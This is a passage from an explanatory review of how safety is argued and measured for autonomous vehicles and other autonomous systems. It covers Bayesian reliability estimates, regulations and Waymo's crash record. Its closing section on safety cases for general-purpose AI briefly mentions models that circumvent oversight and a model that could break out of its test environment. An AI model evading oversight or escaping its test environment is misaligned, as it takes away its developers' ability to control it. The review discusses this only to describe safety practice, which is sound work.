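|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

In the bottom row, the engineers' final confidence is almost the same as their prior confidence, because a short record is weak evidence about a future a hundred times as long. In the top row, the record contributes more to the final confidence, but prior confidence still matters. Rushby estimates that without it, 100,000 hours of failure-free operation give only about a 50% chance of another 100,000 failure-free hours.

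### Miles for automated vehicles

A developer can't plausibly claim much confidence that its robotaxi has no faults. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) therefore starts from a belief that the death rate is below some target. In its example, a company tries to build cars a hundred times safer than human drivers and, before road testing, is 90% confident that it has succeeded. It then wants to be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers.

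The worst prior puts 90% of the probability at the target and the other 10% just above the human rate, because a barely unacceptable car is the hardest to tell from an acceptable one. Raising confidence from 90% to 95% means raising the odds that the car meets the target from 9:1 to 19:1, a factor of about 2.1. Each mile without a death raises these odds very slightly, and 69 million such miles raise them by the required factor.

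The classical zero-failure bound required 275 million miles. A company that started with only 10% confidence would need 476 million, so the conservative method can require either more or less testing than the classical bound. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a strong prior might come from a simple safety monitor, separate from the learned software, that engineers can verify by established methods.

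By the same formula, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase is so large because the example also assumes that no car can do better than one death in 10^15 miles, an assumption that hardly mattered before the death. The worst prior now places the 90% at that limit, and a single death makes it very improbable that a car is that safe. If the company could show that its cars are no better than its target, the requirement would be about 500 million miles, roughly a third as much.

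Waymo's cars have been in at least two fatal crashes, regardless of fault, in about 170 million miles. With two deaths, the formula requires about 3 billion miles. A car that met the target in the example would be involved in about one death every 9 billion miles. Unless the crashes had nothing to do with the cars' driving, it would be hard to keep the 90% belief.

A prior that is the worst case for one question can give an optimistic answer to another. Zhao and colleagues took the worst prior for the expected death rate and used it to calculate the confidence that the rate is below a limit, and the result was too optimistic. An assessor therefore needs a separate proof of the worst case for each question.

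### Bootstrapping from one phase to the next

An airliner type may make a hundred million flights or more over its life, but it might make only a thousand test flights before certification. Rushby argues that certifiers at first need confidence only in perhaps the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, rather than in the type's whole life. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger. He finds that when p_nf is above 0.9, the chance of survival stays well above p_nf as long as the record covers more than a tenth of the total period. He presents this as the first scientific explanation of why certification works in commercial aviation.

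Bishop and colleagues apply the same idea to fleets of automated vehicles. In one example, the developer wants at least a 90% chance of no mishap in each phase and has 80% prior confidence, which allows three times as much future operation as past operation. The developer runs one test vehicle in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. By then, the fleet has completed 13 vehicle-months without a mishap and can run for another 39, or about four months with nine vehicles.

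A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. With a fixed fleet and a multiple of five, two clean months justify another ten. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, and the multiple in calendar time falls to √6 − 1, or about 1.45. If the factory doubles its output after five years, the company has enough confidence for the next 5.8 years instead of 7.2.

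This seems to conflict with the earlier calculation that a crash-free phase can't rule out 3*k* crashes in a phase with *k* times the exposure. That calculation uses only the miles driven, whereas bootstrapping also relies on prior confidence. If p_nf is correct, the chance of any mishap across all the phases is at most 1 − p_nf. But if p_nf is too high, the public faces a larger risk than they have been told about, starting from the first phase.

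In *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance*, Koopman counts the argument that a system is "probably perfect" among those that expose road users to undue risk. Past mistakes support his caution. Bishop and colleagues note that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first control system of the Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it. Both systems were expensive to develop and verify. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) give the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of prior assessments that were badly wrong.

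The method's p_nf also falls abruptly to zero after a single mishap, because one mishap proves that the system has a fault. Bishop and colleagues find this reasonable in the early months, when an accident would be alarming anyway. But a large fleet that meets a realistic target will eventually have accidents, and their method doesn't cover the period when some have happened but too few for ordinary statistics.

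### Good–Turing estimation

The survival formula treats all unknown hazards as a single group. Good–Turing estimation uses the different types of problem a fleet has already had. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new type as the share of past observations that belong to types seen exactly once.

Suppose the shuttle engineers have recorded 400 near misses over a year and sorted them by type, and 30 of them are the only one of their type. The estimated chance that the next near miss will be of a new type is 30/400, or 7.5%. Imagine that one of the 400, picked at random, had happened last. It would have been new to the engineers only if no other near miss shared its type, which is true of 30 of the 400. The next near miss will be the last of 401, so its chance of being new is nearly the same. At 400 near misses a year, the engineers should expect a new type about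 every twelve days at first. Since the 30 is partly a matter of chance, the true figure could easily be 5% or 10%.

The rule can also help detect a heavy tail. In the earlier example, a fleet with ten equally likely hazards and a fleet with ten thousand looked alike in the first million miles. After 50 surprises, the fleet with ten hazards would have met nearly all of them several times, and its estimate would average 0.6%. The fleet with ten thousand would have met almost no type more than once, and its estimate would average 99.5%.

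The estimate works only if the engineers keep recording a type of hazard after they have fixed it. If they stop recording each type once the shuttle can handle it, every type will appear exactly once and the estimate will stay at 100%, however few hazards remain.

The estimate depends just as much on how the engineers sort near misses. They could put a person under an umbrella in the same category as every other pedestrian the camera missed, or separate black umbrellas from striped ones. The estimate moves towards zero as the categories get coarser and towards 100% as they get finer. The engineers should therefore choose the categories before they count, preferably so that one repair would prevent every near miss in a category.

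Even a good estimate of how likely new types of hazard are doesn't account for their severity. The next new type might cause a harmless jolt, or it might be a child behind a parked van. The estimate also covers only hazards that cause near misses. A hazard that causes a crash without an earlier near miss won't be in the log until that crash.

### Environment, independence and classification

All of these estimates assume that the future will resemble the past. Three thousand summer trips are poor evidence of how a shuttle will behave on ice. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an easier change, from winter to summer, with the vehicle unchanged. In its example, adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free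 winter scenarios then replace only about 120 summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios already completed, the thousand winter ones raise the guaranteed confidence from 84% to 90%.

The formulas also assume that demands are independent, but a hundred trips past the same roadworks on the same afternoon are closer to one test than to a hundred. Bishop and colleagues think independence is a tolerable approximation when mishaps are rare. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) drop the assumption and treat the chance of a second failure immediately after the first as another unknown.

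Clusters distort Good–Turing estimates too. If a power cut caused 50 near misses of the same type in one evening, the shuttle's estimate would fall from 7.5% to 30/450, or 6.7%, even though the engineers had learned little about other hazards. Counting the power cut as a single near miss would be better.

Finally, somebody has to decide correctly what counts as a failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) discuss a monitor that either allows a car's planned path or intervenes. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A coarse log might record only that there were four failures, not how many were dangerous. They find that using such a log can lead an assessor to make dangerously optimistic claims, even when trying to be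 conservative.

A more detailed log doesn't remove all the doubt. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the engineers have to simulate what would have happened without braking, and the simulation may be wrong. Salako and Muhammad leave this uncertainty out of their model.

### After a software update

After an update, the clean record and the engineers' confidence that the system has no faults don't automatically apply to the new version. The log of near misses remains more useful, because people with umbrellas will still be on campus. But the log can't include types of trouble that the update introduces, so the old Good–Turing estimate may be too low.

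Even a small change can make old evidence worthless for a particular claim. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, the means by which testers judge whether a result is correct. If an oracle worked well on the previous version of a system but the requirements have since changed slightly, its record gives no reason to think that it is correct for the new requirements.

Engineers can still use the old version's record if they can defend the claim that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues suppose that the old version has driven the 69 million miles without a death. The number of further death-free miles the new version needs depends on how confident the company is in that claim.

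| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The same figures apply if the company moves an unchanged car to a new city. In the last row, the new version needs more miles than the 69 million the old version needed when it started with none. This is because the company started with 90% confidence that the old version met a very demanding target, but has claimed only an 80% chance that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the company can also justify the 90% directly for the new version, it should say so and use that figure.

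More driving with the old version doesn't always help, either. At first it makes both versions look safer, but eventually almost all the remaining doubt is about whether the update made things worse, which can't be resolved by more driving with the old version.

A history of improvement is weak evidence that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues point out that a model fitted to a falling failure rate won't reflect a bad update until the next failure. Regression tests (which repeat earlier tests on the new version) and simulation before release are more relevant. Discarding the old version's record isn't always the cautious choice, though, because any failures in it are also evidence about the developers' ability to find faults.

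A separate, unchanged monitor can preserve some confidence in a system's safety when the main software is updated. Suppose the main software does something dangerous on one trip in 1,000, and engineers are 99% confident that a simple monitor has no faults and would stop it. If the software's failures and the monitor's faults are independent, the chance that a trip ends badly is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. The 99% figure can still apply after an update to the main software, because a monitor with no faults will also handle the new version's mistakes. It may not apply if the monitor is known only to have caught 99% of the old version's mistakes, since the new version may make different ones. In both cases, the monitor still has to detect the hazard.

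### Why critics distrust the numbers

*A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2021) summarises why the confidence calculations that Graydon and Holloway tested gave implausible results on altered examples. None of the methods defined what it means for a claim to be true or for evidence to support it, so two experts could both write 0.9 and mean different things, and their results could not be compared. In some methods, confidence in the conclusion could stay high even when a crucial premise was known to be false. The methods also set no conditions on which arguments they could handle, so they could be applied to arguments with contradictions or gaps.

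Nešić and colleagues respond with formal definitions, rules for what a well-formed argument must contain, and a calculation of the lowest justified confidence. They report that their method gives sensible results on the same altered examples. This test is useful, but they designed the method with those failures in mind, so it doesn't show how the method would handle new ones.

Conservative Bayesian inference is less exposed to this criticism, because it concerns a defined event, such as a death or a mishap, and its worst-case results are proven mathematically. It doesn't protect against a badly chosen prior. In the shuttle example, 3,000 clean trips and 90% prior confidence gave at least a 94% chance of getting through the next 15,000 trips. With 50% prior confidence, the same 3,000 trips would guarantee only a 65% chance. The difference comes entirely from the prior, which is the kind of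 judgement that Graydon and Holloway distrust.

Rushby is more optimistic about probabilities, but he values them mainly for exploring how much each piece of evidence contributes. In one model that combined testing with formal verification, changing the proportion of successful tests had little effect on the estimated probability that the system was correct, but more effect on the estimated probability that the test oracle was correct. A university deciding about its shuttles could similarly try several values of p_nf. If it would run the service at 90% but not at 50%, the engineers need to explain why 90% is the better figure.

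## What regulators, vehicle developers and AI laboratories ask for, 2022 to 2026

The university could decide for itself whether 90% confidence is enough to run its shuttle, but on public roads a government usually has a say too. It can prescribe tests, ask for a safety case before release, monitor the vehicles afterwards, or combine these measures. Four sets of rules for automated road vehicles combine them in different ways.

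| Rules | Prescribed tests | Argument before release | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Yes, based on traffic scenarios | An authority audits the design and the manufacturer's safety management | Manufacturers report on vehicles in service |
| Draft UN regulation | Less reliance on fixed tests and pass marks | A full safety case | Manufacturers monitor and report |
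| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Left to later regulations | Vehicles must meet a legal standard; the detailed evidence is left to later regulations | The government monitors, and inspectors investigate incidents |
| US crash reporting order | None | None | Companies report crashes |

### Type approval in the European Union

In the EU, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) set the rules for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer has to show how the vehicle handles a set of traffic scenarios, let the authority audit its design and safety management, and report on the vehicles in service.

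The manufacturer also chooses its own criterion for the remaining risk. The regulation gives an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation, but allows another measure if the manufacturer can justify it. At 25 miles an hour, the American death rate used earlier is 2.7 per ten million hours, so the indicative figure is a little over a third of that.

Nobody could confirm this figure from the first vehicles on the road, because each approved type was limited to 1,500 registrations a year. Suppose a manufacturer registers 1,500 vehicles and each drives ten hours a day. By the 3/*n* rule, the fleet would need 30 million hours without a death to support the figure with 95% confidence, which would take about five and a half years. The authority therefore has to rely mainly on the audit and the tests.

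In March 2026 the European Commission began lifting the cap, starting with automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds requirements and test scenarios for this use. The car may drive at up to 30 km/h. Testers put an object in its way behind a curve, at the top and bottom of ramps, and in the middle of a parking space, and they also move objects across its path. The approval authority sets the criteria for passing.

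One absolute requirement is that the car avoid every collision with anyone or anything in its path. Suppose the car takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. From 30 km/h, it stops in about 7.5 metres. If someone steps out from behind a pillar 3 metres ahead, the car can stop in time only if it was travelling at less than about 17 km/h. A manufacturer that takes the requirement literally therefore has to slow the car wherever a pillar could hide a person.

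The definition of the standard test obstacle has a weakness. The regulation calls this obstacle the "smallest relevant object" and defines it as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies its size. If the system can't detect a crawling toddler, a toddler-sized dummy doesn't meet the definition, and the car could pass the standard tests without encountering one. The ban on collisions still covers the toddler, and the authority can ask for more tests if someone there notices the gap.

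For events that nobody listed, the operating manual must include strategies for "unexpected incidents" and a process for assessing planned changes to the parking area. These provisions help people respond to surprises but don't require anyone to estimate how common surprises will be. Leaving out that estimate is reasonable for a car that moves slowly in a restricted area, but it would be a serious omission for a city taxi.

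### The United Nations rules

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations voted in June 2026 on two related sets of rules for automated driving. The two sets belong to different treaties and differ in status.

According to Gardner's *UN automated driving regulation* (2026), the global technical regulation was adopted on 24 June. It falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. Each member is expected to begin adding all or part of such a regulation to its national rules, and a member that decides it can't gives written notice with its reasons (NHTSA, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). The vote itself therefore creates no new legal duty for a car company in Michigan.

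The other text is a UN regulation under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July describes it as draft regulation No. 185. It will count as adopted, and enter into force the same day, unless more than a fifth of the agreement's members object within six months, so it is still a draft in late 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave the expected entry into force as roughly a month away, which doesn't match that timetable.

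Both texts require more argument and fewer fixed tests than older vehicle rules. A Japanese co-chair of the working group told the forum in March that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The safety case must contain claims, arguments and evidence, and manufacturers must report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Manufacturers may use simulation if they show that it is credible.

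The main standard of safety is a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* includes a proposal that manufacturers explain how they determine what such a driver would do, without presuming that any one approach is best. One company might compare crash statistics, while another might model how quickly an attentive driver brakes for a cyclist. This flexibility makes sense for vehicles as different as a shuttle and a lorry, but it makes safety cases harder to compare. A vehicle with a very low overall crash rate could still brake too late for cyclists, and one that brakes in time for cyclists could crash more often in other situations.

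A lot depends on the authority that reads the safety case. At a meeting in January, Switzerland asked whether certain required competences also applied to authorities that receive an approval granted elsewhere. The British representative answered that they applied only to the authority granting it. Many countries could therefore accept an approval from a single national authority, the only one required to have the expertise. Rushby worried that perhaps only a developer and one regulator would ever read a given safety case, and mutual recognition makes a mistake by that regulator more serious. China's representative said that China's rules would build on the global draft and add more detailed provisions, so manufacturers there may have less freedom in how they argue for safety.

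The UN rules deal with unlisted behaviour mainly through monitoring. If cars start stopping for plastic bags on motorways, for example, the manufacturer should find out, report it where required, and correct it. A single report may not be enough when a whole fleet fails at once, as when a power cut stopped many Waymo cars in San Francisco. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures. GlobalAutoRegs lists this proposal among several candidate amendments for a second phase of the rules.

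### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, and the government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. Under the Act, ministers must write a statement of safety principles aimed at ensuring that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that these vehicles make roads in Great Britain safer overall.

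Those conditions are separate. If automated taxis were slightly safer per mile than careful drivers, but so cheap that people gave up trains for them and total traffic doubled, the first condition would hold but the second could fail. A reader who wants Koopman's constraint on the transport system to count the value of new trips would probably object to the second condition too.

The Act leaves much of the detail about evidence to later regulations, but is more specific about what happens after release. A company is responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime. The government must monitor how well the vehicles perform against the safety principles and publish reports. It can suspend or withdraw an authorisation.

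Two of its provisions are particularly useful for hazards that nobody listed. First, regulators can act on a "traffic infraction" (something that would be an offence if a human driver did it) even if nobody was hurt. For example, they can investigate a taxi that passes a red light on an empty street. Second, inspectors can investigate incidents to understand and reduce risks, and their job is not to assign blame. A company has more reason to be open with an investigator who isn't building a case against it, although the regulator may still sanction the company.

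### Crash reports in the United States

In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government doesn't approve cars before sale. Many of the standards prescribe tests for equipment such as brakes and lights, but none includes a test of whether a car can drive itself safely. No federal rule requires a safety case.

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and some driver-assistance systems. A 2025 amendment extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five. In 2026 NHTSA asked for its permission to collect the reports to be reinstated for three years. It had streamlined the requirements to reduce the reporting burden and focus on safety-critical information.

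These crash reports are lagging indicators, though a regulator can spot some patterns in them before the company does, or at least before the company admits them. They weren't designed to record cars that illegally pass a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. The Atlanta video and the Austin school district's count supplied that information. Companies also don't have to disclose their fleets' total mileage in the reports.

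The arguments for a lighter system are that no regulator yet knows which tests predict safe driving, and that paperwork can delay cars that would save lives. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes a broader effort to relieve manufacturers of rules, including a January request for comments on "vestigial" standards that may no longer serve a meaningful safety purpose. Removing a rule written for a human driver can be sensible, since a driverless car has little need for a driver's mirror. But someone has to check what each rule achieved, because drivers may have used the required equipment to deal with hazards that the rule never mentioned.

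NHTSA has considered asking for more. In January 2025 it proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which independent assessors would review a company's safety case and safety management. Joining may earn a company some public trust, but the companies with the weakest safety cases have the most reason to stay out. A year later, NHTSA asked for comments on the draft global regulation, including the regulation's effect on innovation and possible conflicts with American standards.

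### Waymo's release criteria and crash record

Waymo has no federal test to pass, so it decides for itself when a new version of its software is ready. *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, by Francesca Favarò and colleagues at Waymo (2023), describes the general approach. It groups hazards into three layers, according to whether they come from the system's architecture (such as a failed sensor), the way the car behaves in traffic, or the running of the service. Under this approach, the company predicts safety before release and keeps checking the prediction against observation afterwards.

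In 2025 Favarò and colleagues published more specific guidance, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, with a dozen criteria for approving a release, including cybersecurity, predicted collision risk, encounters with vulnerable road users and obedience to the rules of the road. A release therefore can't qualify on a low predicted crash rate alone. The paper shows what a careful company would examine, but it doesn't give numerical thresholds that outsiders could use to check a release decision.

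Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, also at Waymo, compared the company's crashes with those of human drivers in a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), and the results favored Waymo. The paper covers 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. The human benchmarks came from similar vehicles and roads in the same places.

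The rate of vehicle-to-vehicle intersection crashes with any reported injury was 96% lower than the human rate (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). The rate of intersection crashes that set off an airbag was 91% lower (76% to 98%). Across all types of crash, the rate of crashes with suspected serious injuries or worse was 85% lower, but the interval was much wider because such crashes are rare. Injury rates were also significantly lower for crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

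The authors work for Waymo, which supplied the mileage, but they took the crash data from federal reports. Any hidden bias would have to be enormous to turn a reduction of at least 87% into an increase. For ordinary injuries, this is better evidence than any argument written before the first car was deployed.

Koopman objects that a lower average doesn't by itself make a system acceptable. The crash comparison mainly addresses the first of his eight constraints, that statistical harm should be no worse than with comparable human drivers. Kusano and colleagues also separated the crashes into eleven types, which partly addresses the constraint about shifting risk onto an identifiable group. They found no type with a significantly higher rate than human drivers had.

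That finding is only as strong as the data for each group. Suppose, using invented numbers, that robotaxis injured three children near schools over a distance in which human drivers would have injured one. If the robotaxis' true rate were the same as the human rate, three or more such crashes would still happen by chance about 8% of the time, so the usual test would find no significant difference. The overall injury rate could be down by 80% while the risk to those children had tripled, and there would be too little data to show the increase.

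The comparison leaves out school-bus violations unless they cause a crash. It also combines results from many versions of the software, so it doesn't guarantee that the next version will do as well.

The injury reduction still matters. If a city banned the cars until they met every constraint, the human drivers they would have replaced could hurt people in the meantime. Koopman's position is easier to accept as a demand to repair a known violation quickly, or to restrict the cars where it occurs, than as a reason to disregard the average. For example, Waymo could keep its cars away from stopped school buses and still serve the rest of the city, provided the cars can locate the buses.

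### The York guidance and machinery

Rules that require a safety case usually don't explain how to write one. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that applies beyond cars. Version 1.1, from July 2026, divides SACE's eight stages into 31 activities. The main change from the 2022 first edition is a revised verification stage.

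The top claim in its template is that the system is sufficiently safe "throughout its entire operational life". Two claims support this, that the system is safe within its defined operating context and that it stays safe outside it. For the second, engineers have to show that the system recognises the boundary of that context, crosses it safely, and has a strategy for keeping the risk as low as possible once outside.

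The template requires engineers to argue separately for confidence at several points, including the list of hazardous scenarios, which may omit some hazards. They have to justify their confidence that the list is sufficient, with evidence about how they produced and checked it, rather than write it in an ellipse and assume that it is complete.

The campus slackline would test both parts of this design. The shuttle is on its marked route in daylight, still within its operating context, so it has no boundary to recognise and the claim about operation outside that context doesn't help. Only the confidence argument could keep the engineers from wrongly claiming completeness, and a careful team could have written a persuasive one without considering slacklines.

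The SACE guidance also covers only activities before deployment. Hawkins and colleagues expect a separate process to manage safety in operation, so following SACE alone would not give the university the camera indicator that exposed the umbrella problem. The guidance does not explicitly address several autonomous systems working together. Hawkins and colleagues also assume that someone has already supplied an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe". These limits are reasonable for an already long document, but they mean that its top claim needs evidence from outside the method.

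The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, due to apply from January 2027, covers machines that work with some autonomy or whose behaviour changes as they learn. Manufacturers must assess hazards that could arise over a machine's life from intended changes in its behaviour, but only those that are foreseeable when the machine goes on the market.

Suppose a warehouse robot learns quicker routes. Its manufacturer should foresee that it may start cutting corners near people, and limit its speed there. If the robot instead learns to push pallets aside, and one falls on someone, the question is whether anyone could have foreseen that behaviour. "Foreseeable" is a fair limit on what a manufacturer must analyse in advance. Behaviour beyond that limit can still be dangerous, so the company using the robot needs a way to notice the first time it moves a pallet.

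### Safety cases for general-purpose AI

People use a general-purpose AI model for thousands of tasks that its developer never tried, whereas a robotaxi does one job. In 2023, AI companies began writing policies for the most severe risks, after METR, which evaluates AI models, introduced the idea. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies under which companies test models for dangerous abilities during training, before deployment and after deployment.

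Safety cases entered discussions of AI models in 2024, when Joshua Clymer and colleagues, and separately Buhl and colleagues, proposed that developers argue explicitly that a model is safe enough to deploy. Both groups pointed to the use of safety cases in established industries. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases part of its research programme that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks.

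Feakins and colleagues at York think that much of this literature uses the term "safety case" without following enough of the practice. Their main complaint is that it mostly covers testing a finished model to decide whether it is safe to deploy, whereas a conventional safety case starts with the concept, shapes the design, and continues until the system is retired. They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of many decisions made during development. Testing an engine with a dead bird checks some of those decisions but can't replace them.

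For an AI model, that would mean recording in the safety case why the developer left certain biological data out of training, or rejected a design whose reasoning would be harder to inspect. Feakins and colleagues also object to a published example in which evidence directly supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. Without an argument connecting the evidence to the claim, the reader has to guess why a model that fails a set of hacking tests couldn't help with an attack nobody has tried.

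Some of their other objections are more debatable. They criticise turning successful arguments into hard standards, because safety cases are supposed to change with the system. Yet Rushby wanted industries to develop shared templates so that more people would scrutinise them, and a standard can require a company to answer a question without prescribing the answer. They also reject the suggestion that reviewers read a "risk case" alongside the safety case, partly because risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. But Bloomfield and Rushby's countercase, which comes from within safety engineering, has much the same purpose.

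The comparison with engines is also limited. An engineer chooses an engine's parts and knows roughly what each contributes. An AI model's abilities are harder to predict, so an early hazard analysis will probably miss more. This makes it more important to keep the safety case up to date through development and use, as Feakins and colleagues want, but it also makes testing the finished model more important than testing a finished propeller.

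They are more convincing about organisations, where they criticise a paper for implying that arguments about culture and training matter only for less capable systems. Uber's poor safety culture contributed to the Tempe crash, which is a good reason to doubt that implication. The developer of a more capable model can still ignore a warning, and a failure could do more harm.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports on the limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. Staff then built new tests from those failures, improved the model's training, and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access.

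This resembles the repair of the shuttle's camera, in that a small group met the problem first, somebody noticed, and the company stopped before it continued. OpenAI concluded that the experience supported gradual deployment. The experience also shows how little the original tests could establish. The new tests have a similar weakness, because OpenAI built them from failures that had already happened. If each long task brings a different kind of failure, the model could pass every new test and still be nearly as likely as before to surprise its users.

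When the rules begin to apply also matters, because a model can act on a company's own computers long before any customer sees it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires an assessment of severe risks for models deployed externally. The assessment covers internal use only in some cases, for risks from models that circumvent oversight. In August, OpenAI described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models intended for deployment. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and tests.

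In September 2026 OpenAI went further and said that safety cases should be required before frontier training runs continue. These cases would come much earlier than the deployment cases that Feakins and colleagues criticise. They would also have to rely on different evidence, because the finished model doesn't exist yet. Developers can examine the computers it will run on, the limits on its access, and the measurements that would make them stop, and they can test the partly trained model at intervals.

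AI laboratories will find it harder than car companies to reuse their experience with earlier versions. A car company can sometimes carry over part of an old version's record by arguing that its update is no worse, but an AI training run is meant to produce a model that can do things the previous one couldn't. Even if a laboratory has good evidence that last week's model couldn't break out of its test environment, this week's model may be better at the skills it would need to do so.
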